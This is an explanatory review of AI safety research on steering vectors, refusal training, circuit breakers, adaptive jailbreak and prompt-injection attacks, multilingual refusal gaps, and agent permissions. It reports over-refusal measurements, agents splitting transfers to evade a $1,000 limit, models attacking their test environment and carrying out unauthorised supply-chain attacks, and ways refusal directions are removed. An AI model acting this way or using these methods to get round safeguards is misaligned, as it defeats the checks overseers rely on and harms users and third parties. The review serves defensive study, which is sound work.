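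O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model refuse more harmful requests in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They asked it for instructions for a Molotov cocktail, listed the features that were active while it refused, and tested which of them increased refusals when turned up. The best one, feature 22373 of 24,576, generalised well beyond Molotov cocktails. The table compares clamping that feature at two values with adding a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal columns show results on WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, and the last column gives the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several turns.

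| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General exam (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Crescendo success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% | 55.9% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% | 29.4% |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 42.7% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 32.6% |

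Clamping looks very successful in the first column of O'Brien and colleagues' results, but with the feature clamped at 12, the model also refused two-thirds of safe prompts. It lost most of its general knowledge too, judging by its MMLU score against the 25% expected from guessing. Refusals don't explain the lost knowledge, because the steered model never refused an MMLU question. The feature therefore seems to be involved in much more than refusal.

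The system prompt did better against Crescendo than either clamping setting and barely lowered exam scores. But it raised needless refusals from 21.6% to 55.2% on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Clamping at 12 raised them less.

### From a readable signal to a corrected answer

Much of this work is motivated by the hope that once researchers can read the right answer in a model's activations, they can make the model give it. Basu and colleagues tested this in a medical experiment. The probe described earlier detected hazards from the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's answers identified only 45% of them.

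A physician wrote half of the 400 messages as vignettes, and 132 of these described hazards such as overdoses, drug interactions and obstetric emergencies. The other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 of these described hazards. The model acted as a triage assistant and answered in free text. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted the hazard as caught if it found such a phrase.

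Basu and colleagues compared four ways of getting a model to catch hazards it had missed. The first used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which a developer can set by hand. The other three used Qwen. One clamped the 20 sparse autoencoder features most strongly associated with hazards. The other two, "activation patching" and a "truthfulness separator vector", each took the average activations for caught hazards, subtracted the average for missed ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations.

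| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: hazard features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
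| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The changes in Steerling look like noise. The best setting switched the hazard concepts off, which should have made the model miss more hazards, and changing random concepts corrected more misses than changing the hazard concepts. Steerling was also a poor model to test. Among the real patient messages, it flagged 4 of the 12 hazards and 62 of the 188 harmless messages, about a third of each, so its flags did not distinguish hazards from harmless messages. Nearly all of its concept activations (99.92%) were below 0.01, which suggests that most of its computation bypassed the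 concepts.

The autoencoder result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The researchers passed the autoencoder's reconstructed activations to the model's later layers. These reconstructions are never exact, so one would expect at least a few answers to change whichever features were clamped, but none did, even with random features. The intervention may hardly have affected the output, in which case the result is weak evidence about the hazard features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. The autoencoder was also trained on only 62,662 tokens, which is very few for its roughly 117 million weights. An average of 1,455 of its features were active on each token, compared with 32 for the Phi-3 autoencoder.

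Activation patching and the separator vector are nearly the same method. Both add the difference in activations between caught and missed hazards at the last token of the prompt, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At a strength of 5, they gained 11 and 10 cases respectively, while a random vector lost 6, so the direction clearly mattered. The separator vector did best at a strength of 10, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at that strength.

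Even this best result is modest. Qwen caught 65 of the 144 hazards before steering. With steering, it caught 19 more but missed 4 it had previously caught, for a total of 80 (56%). It would still miss 64 patients who needed urgent help.

Qwen wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless messages before steering, but Basu and colleagues don't report how many it flagged afterwards. That number matters because a vector that simply makes the model more likely to write "call your doctor" would also correct misses. If steering had flipped 24% of the 216 harmless messages that Qwen had handled correctly, the same rate as for the missed hazards, it would have added about 52 false alarms, which might lead a clinic to turn the assistant off.

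The 56% figure may also be too high for two reasons. The researchers tested the vector on the same 144 cases they had used to build it. They also had Qwen's words chosen partly at random in the baseline run but always used the most likely word in the steered runs. That difference alone would have changed some answers, which may be why even a random vector at strength 1 corrected seven misses and turned seven catches into misses.

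Keyword scoring is a bigger problem. Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the list of phrases. With a better list, Qwen's baseline rises from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 misses were probably adequate advice worded differently. The researchers point out that the same list scored both steered and unsteered answers. But they also used those scores to build the vector, so it may partly encode a choice of phrase instead of a failure to act on a danger.

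The gap between 98.2% and 45% overstates the difference between the probe and Qwen's answers, because the two figures measure different things. By accuracy, the probe was right on about 96% of the messages and Qwen's answers on about 70%. The probe's task was also easy, because nearly all the hazards were vignettes by a physician and most of the harmless messages came from real patients. A classifier with no medical knowledge would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of about 0.83, if it called every vignette a hazard and every real message harmless. The probe did better, but it already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the model's first layer, before most of the processing. Much of what it detected may have been vocabulary and style rather than a judgement that Qwen had made and failed to express.

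A sentence in the prompt might have worked as well as the steering vector. Basu and colleagues tried one that asked for careful attention to signs of urgency, but they tested it only on Steerling and show the result in a chart without giving numbers, so we can't tell whether steering works better than prompting. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a strong signal in the activations doesn't mean simple steering along it will correct the output. They suggest using the probe separately to flag doubtful cases for a person to review, without steering.

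### Side effects on safety

Steering can also achieve its aim and still make a model less safe. People often complain that models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) built vectors to reduce these refusals, using five methods on four models. To preserve justified refusals, they included refusals of harmful requests among their examples of good behaviour.

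They then measured how often the model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, how safe its answers to plainly harmful requests were, and how safe those answers remained when a jailbreak prompt came before the request. The jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests. These are the results for the simplest method, which subtracts one average from another.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe under jailbreaks |
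|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering halved Llama 3.1 8B's safety under jailbreaks. A developer who checked only the first two columns would probably still release the steered model, since it answers more harmless requests and is nearly as safe as before on harmful ones. Tests of general knowledge and fluency did not reveal the problem either, because for most methods the scores barely changed. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that only two included tests for effects on closely related behaviour, and none included tests of whether that behaviour survived an attack.

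They argue that a jailbreak works partly by making the model's activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. When they plotted Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model answer harmless-looking requests more often will therefore also make it answer disguised harmful ones more often. Similarly, when they steered models to rely on the text in a prompt over the models' own memory, irrelevant text misled the models more easily.

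A steering vector can weaken a model's refusals even when the developer built it for another purpose. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a vector made from 400 prompts that asked for answers in JSON, a format that other software can read. In Llama 2 7B, the vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers to the 400 plain requests in the HarmBench set from zero to 11.5%.

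A vector for general compliance did much worse. Without it, Llama 3 8B refused only 2 of 100 harmless requests, and with it, none. But the share of HarmBench requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 2% to 38.5%, or from 8 requests to 154. A developer who tested only harmless requests would see the small improvement and miss the increase in harmful answers.

Steering can also make deliberate attacks more successful. Xiong and colleagues ran an automated attack that rewrites a request using a mix of persuasive strategies until the model complies. It succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama 2, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The attackers could only send prompts and had no access to the steering. The JSON vector raised the success rates of two other attacks by less, from 10% to 14% and from 20% to 26%. These tests used only 50 requests,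 so the increases amount to two and three requests.

Adding a steering vector for JSON can also affect refusal. Suppose the model refuses when its activations h lie far enough along some direction w, meaning that w·h exceeds a threshold. Adding the JSON vector v, scaled by a positive number m, changes w·h by m(w·v), which is zero only if v is exactly at right angles to w. If v points even slightly against w, the score of every request drops, and the model stops refusing harmful requests that were just above the threshold and now fall below it.

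Li and colleagues tested this account on six models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. They steered the models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of them meant to affect refusal, and measured how often two simple jailbreaks succeeded at several steering strengths. Depending on the vector, the success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. They also calculated each vector's cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction, which the next section describes. In five of the six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on one of the jailbreaks, which dictates how the answer must begin. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise that jailbreak's success rate by about 18 points more per unit of strength than a vector with a cosine of zero.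 Only the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect attacks. Steering towards sycophancy made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards prejudice against LGBTQ people made them less successful, because that vector pointed along the refusal direction. Larger Qwen models also reacted more strongly to steering than smaller ones. Most of the evidence on side effects comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the Qwen trend gives no reason to expect the side effects to disappear in larger models.

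If overlap with refusal is the cause, removing the overlap should help, and it partly does. When Li and colleagues removed the part of their vectors that lay along the refusal direction, the effect on attacks shrank. But one of the five methods Goyal and Daumé tested uses the same principle, making the steering vector perpendicular to a direction for justified refusal, and it still reduced safety under jailbreaks from 55% to 30% on Llama 3.1 8B. A single refusal direction probably doesn't fully explain what keeps a model safe under attack. Xiong and colleagues had some early success with a more direct remedy, which mixes harmful prompts into the examples used to build the vector. Goyal and Daumé also did this and still saw large losses, so a developer should test the result rather than assume the remedy worked.

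Steering can also affect behaviours other than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to three small models, targeting one behaviour at a time and measuring all the others, with 17 datasets in total. It summarised the side effects as a root mean square, the square root of the average squared change in the untargeted scores. If one of four such scores moves by 20 points and the others don't move, the result is 10. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on this measure. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, and in moral and political judgements.

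So a developer who tests a steered model with a science or reasoning exam is checking the areas where damage is least likely. The side effects also differed in direction between models. Steering against made-up answers moved Gemma 2 2B to the political left and Llama 3.1 8B to the right. Results from one model are therefore weak evidence of the side effects in another.

A vector from a narrow source can also have broad effects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) computed a vector from a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. Steering Qwen 3.5 27B with it produced harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, most of them unrelated to programming.

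### From chat to agents

Developers usually choose a steering strength by looking at single answers in a chat. Many models now work as agents that carry out a task in several steps, call software tools and read the results. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether a strength chosen in one setting has the same effect in the other.

Pinto used a measure adapted from pharmacology, the strength at which a vector produces half its maximum effect. For each model, he applied the same vector at many strengths, first in a chat and then in an agent given the same instructions plus tools. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a vector that suppresses refusal reached half its maximum effect at a strength of 17.0 in chat but 6.2 in the agent. The strength required was also lower in the agent for Gemma 3 12B (by about 38%) and OLMo 2 7B (by about 31%), but about a fifth higher for Llama 3.1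 8B. Qwen 2.5 3B showed no clear difference.

The vectors worked in both settings and had almost equal maximum effects, but the strength needed to produce a given effect differed. If a developer uses the Qwen vector to reduce needless refusals, for example, they might set its strength to 17 after testing in chat. When the model works as an agent, that setting is nearly three times the strength needed for half the effect, so it will suppress far more refusals than intended.

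Comparing steering in chat and in an agent at a single strength can be misleading. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect in the agent was 7% of the effect in chat at one strength and 111% at another, so a researcher who tested only one strength could report either that agents weaken steering or that they strengthen it. The remedy is to measure the effect across the whole range of strengths in the setting where the model will be used.

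Pinto found no simple way to predict how the dose changes between chat and the agent. Activations were about 9% to 14% smaller in the agent, so a steering vector of fixed size is larger relative to them. That would predict a lower dose for every model, but Llama needed a higher one. He also preregistered a prediction that Gemma would need a higher dose in the agent, and it needed a lower one. The evidence that some models need a higher dose is thin because it comes from Llama alone, and Llama's difference is no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule for which strengths to include. The evidence for lower doses in the other models is stronger. All of the models are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to the agents companies deploy today.

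### Steering only when it is needed

Most of these failures come from adding the same vector to every token of every request. A newer approach checks the activations first. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers, using 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake and the affected user asked about it. The classifier gives a direction v̂, scaled to a length of 1, and a boundary b on that direction. For each token, the system calculates how far the activations lie along the direction, ρ = h·v̂. If ρ is above the boundary, nothing happens. If it is below, one version of the method moves the token to the other side by reflection:

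h′ = h + 2α(b − ρ)·v̂

With α = 1 and the boundary at 2, a token at −1 moves to 5, a token at 1.9 moves to 2.1, and a token at 3 does not move. A second version moves every token below the boundary to a fixed target on the honest side.

This method has been more successful than anything in the medical experiment, and on larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Herbster and colleagues took the honesty direction from their 50 scenarios and applied it to four quite different tests with Llama:

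- On MASK, a benchmark that puts pressure on models to say things they don't believe, the honesty score rose from 53.6% to 75.5% with reflection and 81.2% with the fixed target.
- In Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the rest of the crew, steering only the impostors raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 80% and 95%.
- On AuditBench, where an investigating agent tries to uncover a behaviour that a model has learned to conceal, the investigator succeeded in roughly 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for an earlier honesty-steering tool.
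- A version of Llama that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice went from 46.2% on MASK to 74.6% and 79.4%.

These tests come closer to outcome tests than a score on the original scenarios would, because the dishonesty had different causes: instructions in the prompt, the incentives of a game, and changes to the weights. In the last two tests, a direction taken from the original model still worked after the model was fine-tuned. Basu and colleagues, by contrast, built and tested their vector on the same cases.

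The crewmates' win rate in Among Us is limited evidence that steering made the impostors more honest, because impostors also lose when they play badly. The fixed-target version, which produced the 95% win rate, reduced Llama's general abilities when it steered towards honesty, because ordinary text from exams and everyday requests often fell on the wrong side of the boundary. Reflection preserved Llama's abilities best, so its 80% win rate is better evidence that the impostors became more honest, not just less competent.

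The new methods also kept working over multiple turns of conversation. Herbster and colleagues gave the model a malicious system prompt and had it talk for five turns about its own failures or ten turns with a distressed user. All the steering methods kept it honest or compassionate. Adding the same vector everywhere made the model repeat itself much more, and its answers to distressed users became less coherent from turn to turn. Reflection caused the least repetition. An AI judge scored honesty and compassion, so those results depend on its accuracy.

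Steering only certain requests has also helped with other behaviours, though not reliably. Siu and colleagues tested a method that steers only when a request resembles the ones it is meant for. When they steered models to comply with harmful requests, it was as effective as constant steering at full strength and caused fewer side effects. It did badly on social bias, probably because prompts about bias look much like ordinary ones and the steering switched on too often. When they used it to stop Llama 3.1 8B from contradicting the text it had been given, the model became partly jailbroken and more openly prejudiced.

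Honesty may suit this approach better than most goals, because honest and dishonest answers produced clearly separate activations, even for single tokens. Jailbreaks are designed to remove this kind of separation between harmful and harmless requests. Herbster and colleagues leave refusal to future work, so their results don't show whether honesty steering makes a model easier to jailbreak, as steering with a JSON vector did for Llama 2.

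## Refusal training and defences against jailbreaks

Steering vectors often weaken refusal as a side effect. Developers train models to refuse because a model that has only been pre-trained continues text, and the natural continuation of a question about breaking into a house is an answer.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually train refusal in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Preference training then makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes its own answers and a second model, trained on people's ratings, scores them. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the scoring model and trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

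A model trained on many examples of declining harmful requests should learn to decline such requests, including ones it has never seen. Models do this on standard lists of prompts. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama 2 7B complied with none of them, and the chat version of Gemma 7B complied with 2.1%. Newer models do so well on such lists that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the company's older standard tests relatively saturated. OpenAI now reports results on harder cases, built from conversations that its existing models handled badly.

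### Refusal in the opening words

Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the base model, which had no refusal training, and made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow an apology. Refusal training could therefore get a near-perfect score by changing only the first few words of each answer.

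To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models at each position k in a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(k) = Σ p(w) × log[p(w)/q(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability that the chat model gives to w as the next token, after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and q(w) is the base model's probability for the same token. The sum covers every possible token, and the divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. For example, suppose the only possible first tokens are "Sorry" and "Sure". If the chat model gives them 99% and 1% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the chat model gives them 55% and 45% and the base model gives them 50% each, it is 0.005.

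The chat models diverged sharply from their base models for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would have. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the harmful answer's opening, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning exploits the same weakness. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the opening tokens.

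The usual training methods make this shortcut likely. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in recovering from one.

Qi and colleagues added such practice through training examples that begin harmfully and turn into refusals, which often made the model more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect from a staged form of preference training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, and the models resisted harmful openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models still register harm internally deep into a harmful answer. This signal is clearest at the marker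 that opens the assistant's turn, which is easy to reinsert partway through the answer. Developers can therefore reduce shallow refusal, although deeper refusal can still fail against other attacks.

### One refusal direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a direction from the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they removed this direction from the activations at every layer and token, the models stopped refusing most of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. They describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal.

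Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing unsafe requests and declining tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found that they differed. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, a trade-off between justified and needless refusals, but removing one left other components of refusal in place. This fits Goyal and Daumé's result that a steering vector can weaken safety under jailbreaks even when it is perpendicular to a refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes earlier work that separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it.

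The corrections matter more for theory than for security, because anyone who can download a model's weights can still disable much of its refusal with a simple calculation, even if a few components of that refusal remain.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers were meant to protect a model after refusal has failed. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduced the method, which fine-tunes a model so that its activations become useless for continuing a harmful answer. It grew out of RMU, the unlearning method that replaces activations with noise.

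The loss has two parts. For harmful text, it compares the activations of the original model, h₀, with those of the model in training, h:

L₁ = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

The loss reaches zero once the two vectors are at right angles, for example when training has moved activations of (3, 4) to (4, −3). The maximum stops training from pushing them any further. For benign text, the second part penalises any change:

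L₂ = ‖h₀ − h‖

At step t of T, the total loss is α(1 − t/2T)·L₁ + α(t/2T)·L₂, where α is a constant. Training starts with all the weight on L₁, the loss for disrupting harmful text, and ends with equal weight on both losses. The harmful examples are mostly answers with the requests removed, because a model given the request would refuse and never enter the state that training is meant to disrupt. The benign examples include ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, proper refusals.

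Zou and colleagues expected this training to stop attacks that nobody had yet invented. They argued that the internal state a model needs to write a bomb recipe doesn't depend on how the user asks for it, so training that disrupts that state should work however the attack is worded.

The first results supported circuit breakers. Across nine kinds of attack and a test without any attack, the average success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's score on a test of conversation barely changed. The success rate for starting the model's reply with a harmful opening fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Training had included none of these attacks, although Zou and colleagues chose their settings using attack prompts from the same benchmark's validation set.

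One of the nine attacks changes the numbers that represent the words of a prompt instead of the words themselves. Zou and colleagues had measured a 9.6% success rate for it on Llama 3. About a month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to this kind of attack. The attack requires access to the model's weights, and Zou and colleagues had called it an unrealistically strong threat. Schwinn's result therefore did not show whether text prompts alone could defeat circuit breakers.

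### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, tuned to each defence, and didn't limit computing power.

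There were four kinds of attack. Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which changes to a prompt would help. Reinforcement learning trains another model to write better attacks. Search methods keep the most promising prompts and vary them over many rounds. The fourth kind came from more than 500 people in an online competition. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack that seemed most likely to work against each defence, and checked the successes by hand in case the automatic judge had wrongly counted them.

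Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested. The defences relied on prompt instructions, training, filters, or secret signals intended to reveal tampering.

Three defences train the model to resist attacks. The attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against circuit breakers on 100% of its targets. The other two defences, MetaSecAlign and StruQ, are meant to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for a user. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ failed in every case tested.

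Four of the defences were filters, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. Adaptive search got past three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outside attacker may not get. But the competitors also got past the filters, with 123 successful injections under the strictest setting.

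Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own benchmark, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They also compared the search program with people on a smaller set of scenarios, where the program broke 69% and the people broke all of them. The human result counts a scenario as broken if any competitor broke it, so it is weak evidence of what one person could do in a few hours.

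The trained defences don't all fail for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that learn from known attacks, and argue that such defences don't carry over to new attacks. This fits circuit breakers poorly, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers and deliberately avoided training on attacks. A more likely weak point is their assumption that the model's internal state when it gives a harmful answer is the same however the user asks. An attack that disguises the request may lead the model to a harmful answer through activations that training never disrupted. No one has tested this explanation directly, but plots by Goyal and Daumé, in which disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones, give it some support.

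### Weaker refusal in other languages

Refusal can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, translated harmful requests into five Indian languages. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7% of them in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages.

Kompella and Mahajan looked for the cause mainly in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. In its middle layers, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the others. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal came in later layers and was almost at right angles to that direction. Those later layers also relied on different parts of the network for different languages. They conclude that the model detects harm in every language but doesn't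 reliably refuse when it does.

An intervention supports this. Strengthening the harm direction at every step of the model's reply made it refuse 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. It refused only 4% of harmless requests. The effect on the quality of its writing was not measured.

However, detection was also somewhat weaker outside English. In the Indian languages, the gap between harmful and harmless activations was smaller by about a third or more, and a probe was about seven percentage points less accurate, so a weaker signal may be part of the problem. A developer who tests refusal only in English will overestimate how safe the model is for hundreds of millions of people.

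### Refusing in words and acting with tools

An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models the role of a bank assistant with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. Each model handled every request three times, once in plain chat, once with a money-transfer tool that blocked forbidden transfers, and once with the tool set to let them through. The requests were ordinary instructions without jailbreaks.

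In chat, Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules. With the tool, it broke or tried to break them in 63% of the plainest cases and in 85% of cases that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B, with the tool, committed no violations in the plainest cases but did so in 76% of the internal adjustment cases. In one example, a model that the paper doesn't identify was asked to move $2,000. In chat, it replied that the amount was over the limit. With the tool, it announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice. The abstract says both models complied perfectly in chat, but the paper's results show Mistral suggesting violations in up to 18% of some kinds of case.

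The paper also argues that blocking forbidden transfers hides how often a model attempts them, because Llama attempted violations in 82% of one group of cases and completed them in 41%. The completion rate is exactly half the attempt rate, and half the runs with tools were in the setting that blocked these transfers, so the gap may come from how the researchers counted. The difference between chat and tools is much too large to explain this way.

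Both models are old, and newer ones are trained to work with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which an agent faced very hard or impossible hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. With production safeguards off for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra's result did not hold in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported later that month that the model had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people's systems depend on.

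### Permissions enforced outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that refusal training is the wrong kind of tool for agents. A bomb recipe is harmful whoever asks for it, so a model can learn to recognise it from the text. A command to delete user 7731 is harmless if the agent's user authorised it and harmful if it came from a stranger's web page. An action is safe in this respect only if it stays within the authority the user granted. Li and Zhao say that this authority is missing from what the model reads, so no amount of training on text can teach the model to stay within it.

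Under one proposal, the model would only suggest actions, and a separate program holding the list of permissions would allow each action, narrow it or ask a person. This follows the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives a program only the access its task requires. In a case cited in support of the proposal, safety training made matters worse. A base model without that training refused an injected request to delete an account as part of a supposed quality check, while a model trained to resist injections carried out such requests 78% of the time.

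The bank experiment supports the proposal but not all of the reasoning behind it. The models' instructions included the limit and the ban on splitting payments, and the models broke them anyway, so missing information can't be the whole problem. A program that checked each transfer against $1,000 would have stopped every oversized payment, but it would also have approved two payments of $1,000 unless it was written to add them up. Li and Zhao list how to specify authority as an open problem, and for a task like "sort out my travel", nobody has written down the permissions.

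The claim that training is structurally unable to make actions safe looks too strong. Astra blocked 99.79% of prompt injections from OpenAI's own automated attacker, compared with 96.23% before, so about one-eighteenth as many got through. A determined outsider may succeed more often, but training clearly changed how the model acted.

A guard outside the model isn't necessarily safer. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 21 defence set-ups for agents that browse the web, using pop-ups that looked like ordinary sign-in or security notices. The defences included detectors and guards that use a model to judge whether each proposed action fits the user's task. Attackers who knew how a defence worked and had up to ten rounds of feedback got the agent to complete the harmful action about 92% of the time on average.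 Li and Zhao suggest a more mechanical defence, a rule that an agent may type a password only on a named website. This would work however convincing the pop-up was, but it would also block some legitimate tasks, and their paper doesn't measure how many.

### Layered classifiers

The best evidence that defences against jailbreaks can work comes from companies that use several defences together on one model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate many examples from it, and trained the classifiers on them.

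Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked that design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. People got past it by scattering a forbidden question across a long harmless text, or by having the model answer in disguised language that the output classifier could not interpret without seeing the question. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. Because it took a lot of compute, they later added a first stage that takes less and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, this first stage is a linear probe on the model's activations, which uses internal signals without steering the model.

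Paid testers looked for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk break if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
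|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and achieved one high-risk break. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which here means one that works on all eight questions. This is a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts.

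The ranking of the four systems is less certain because there were so few breaks. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The payments and questions also changed between rounds. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote about the two-stage system that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

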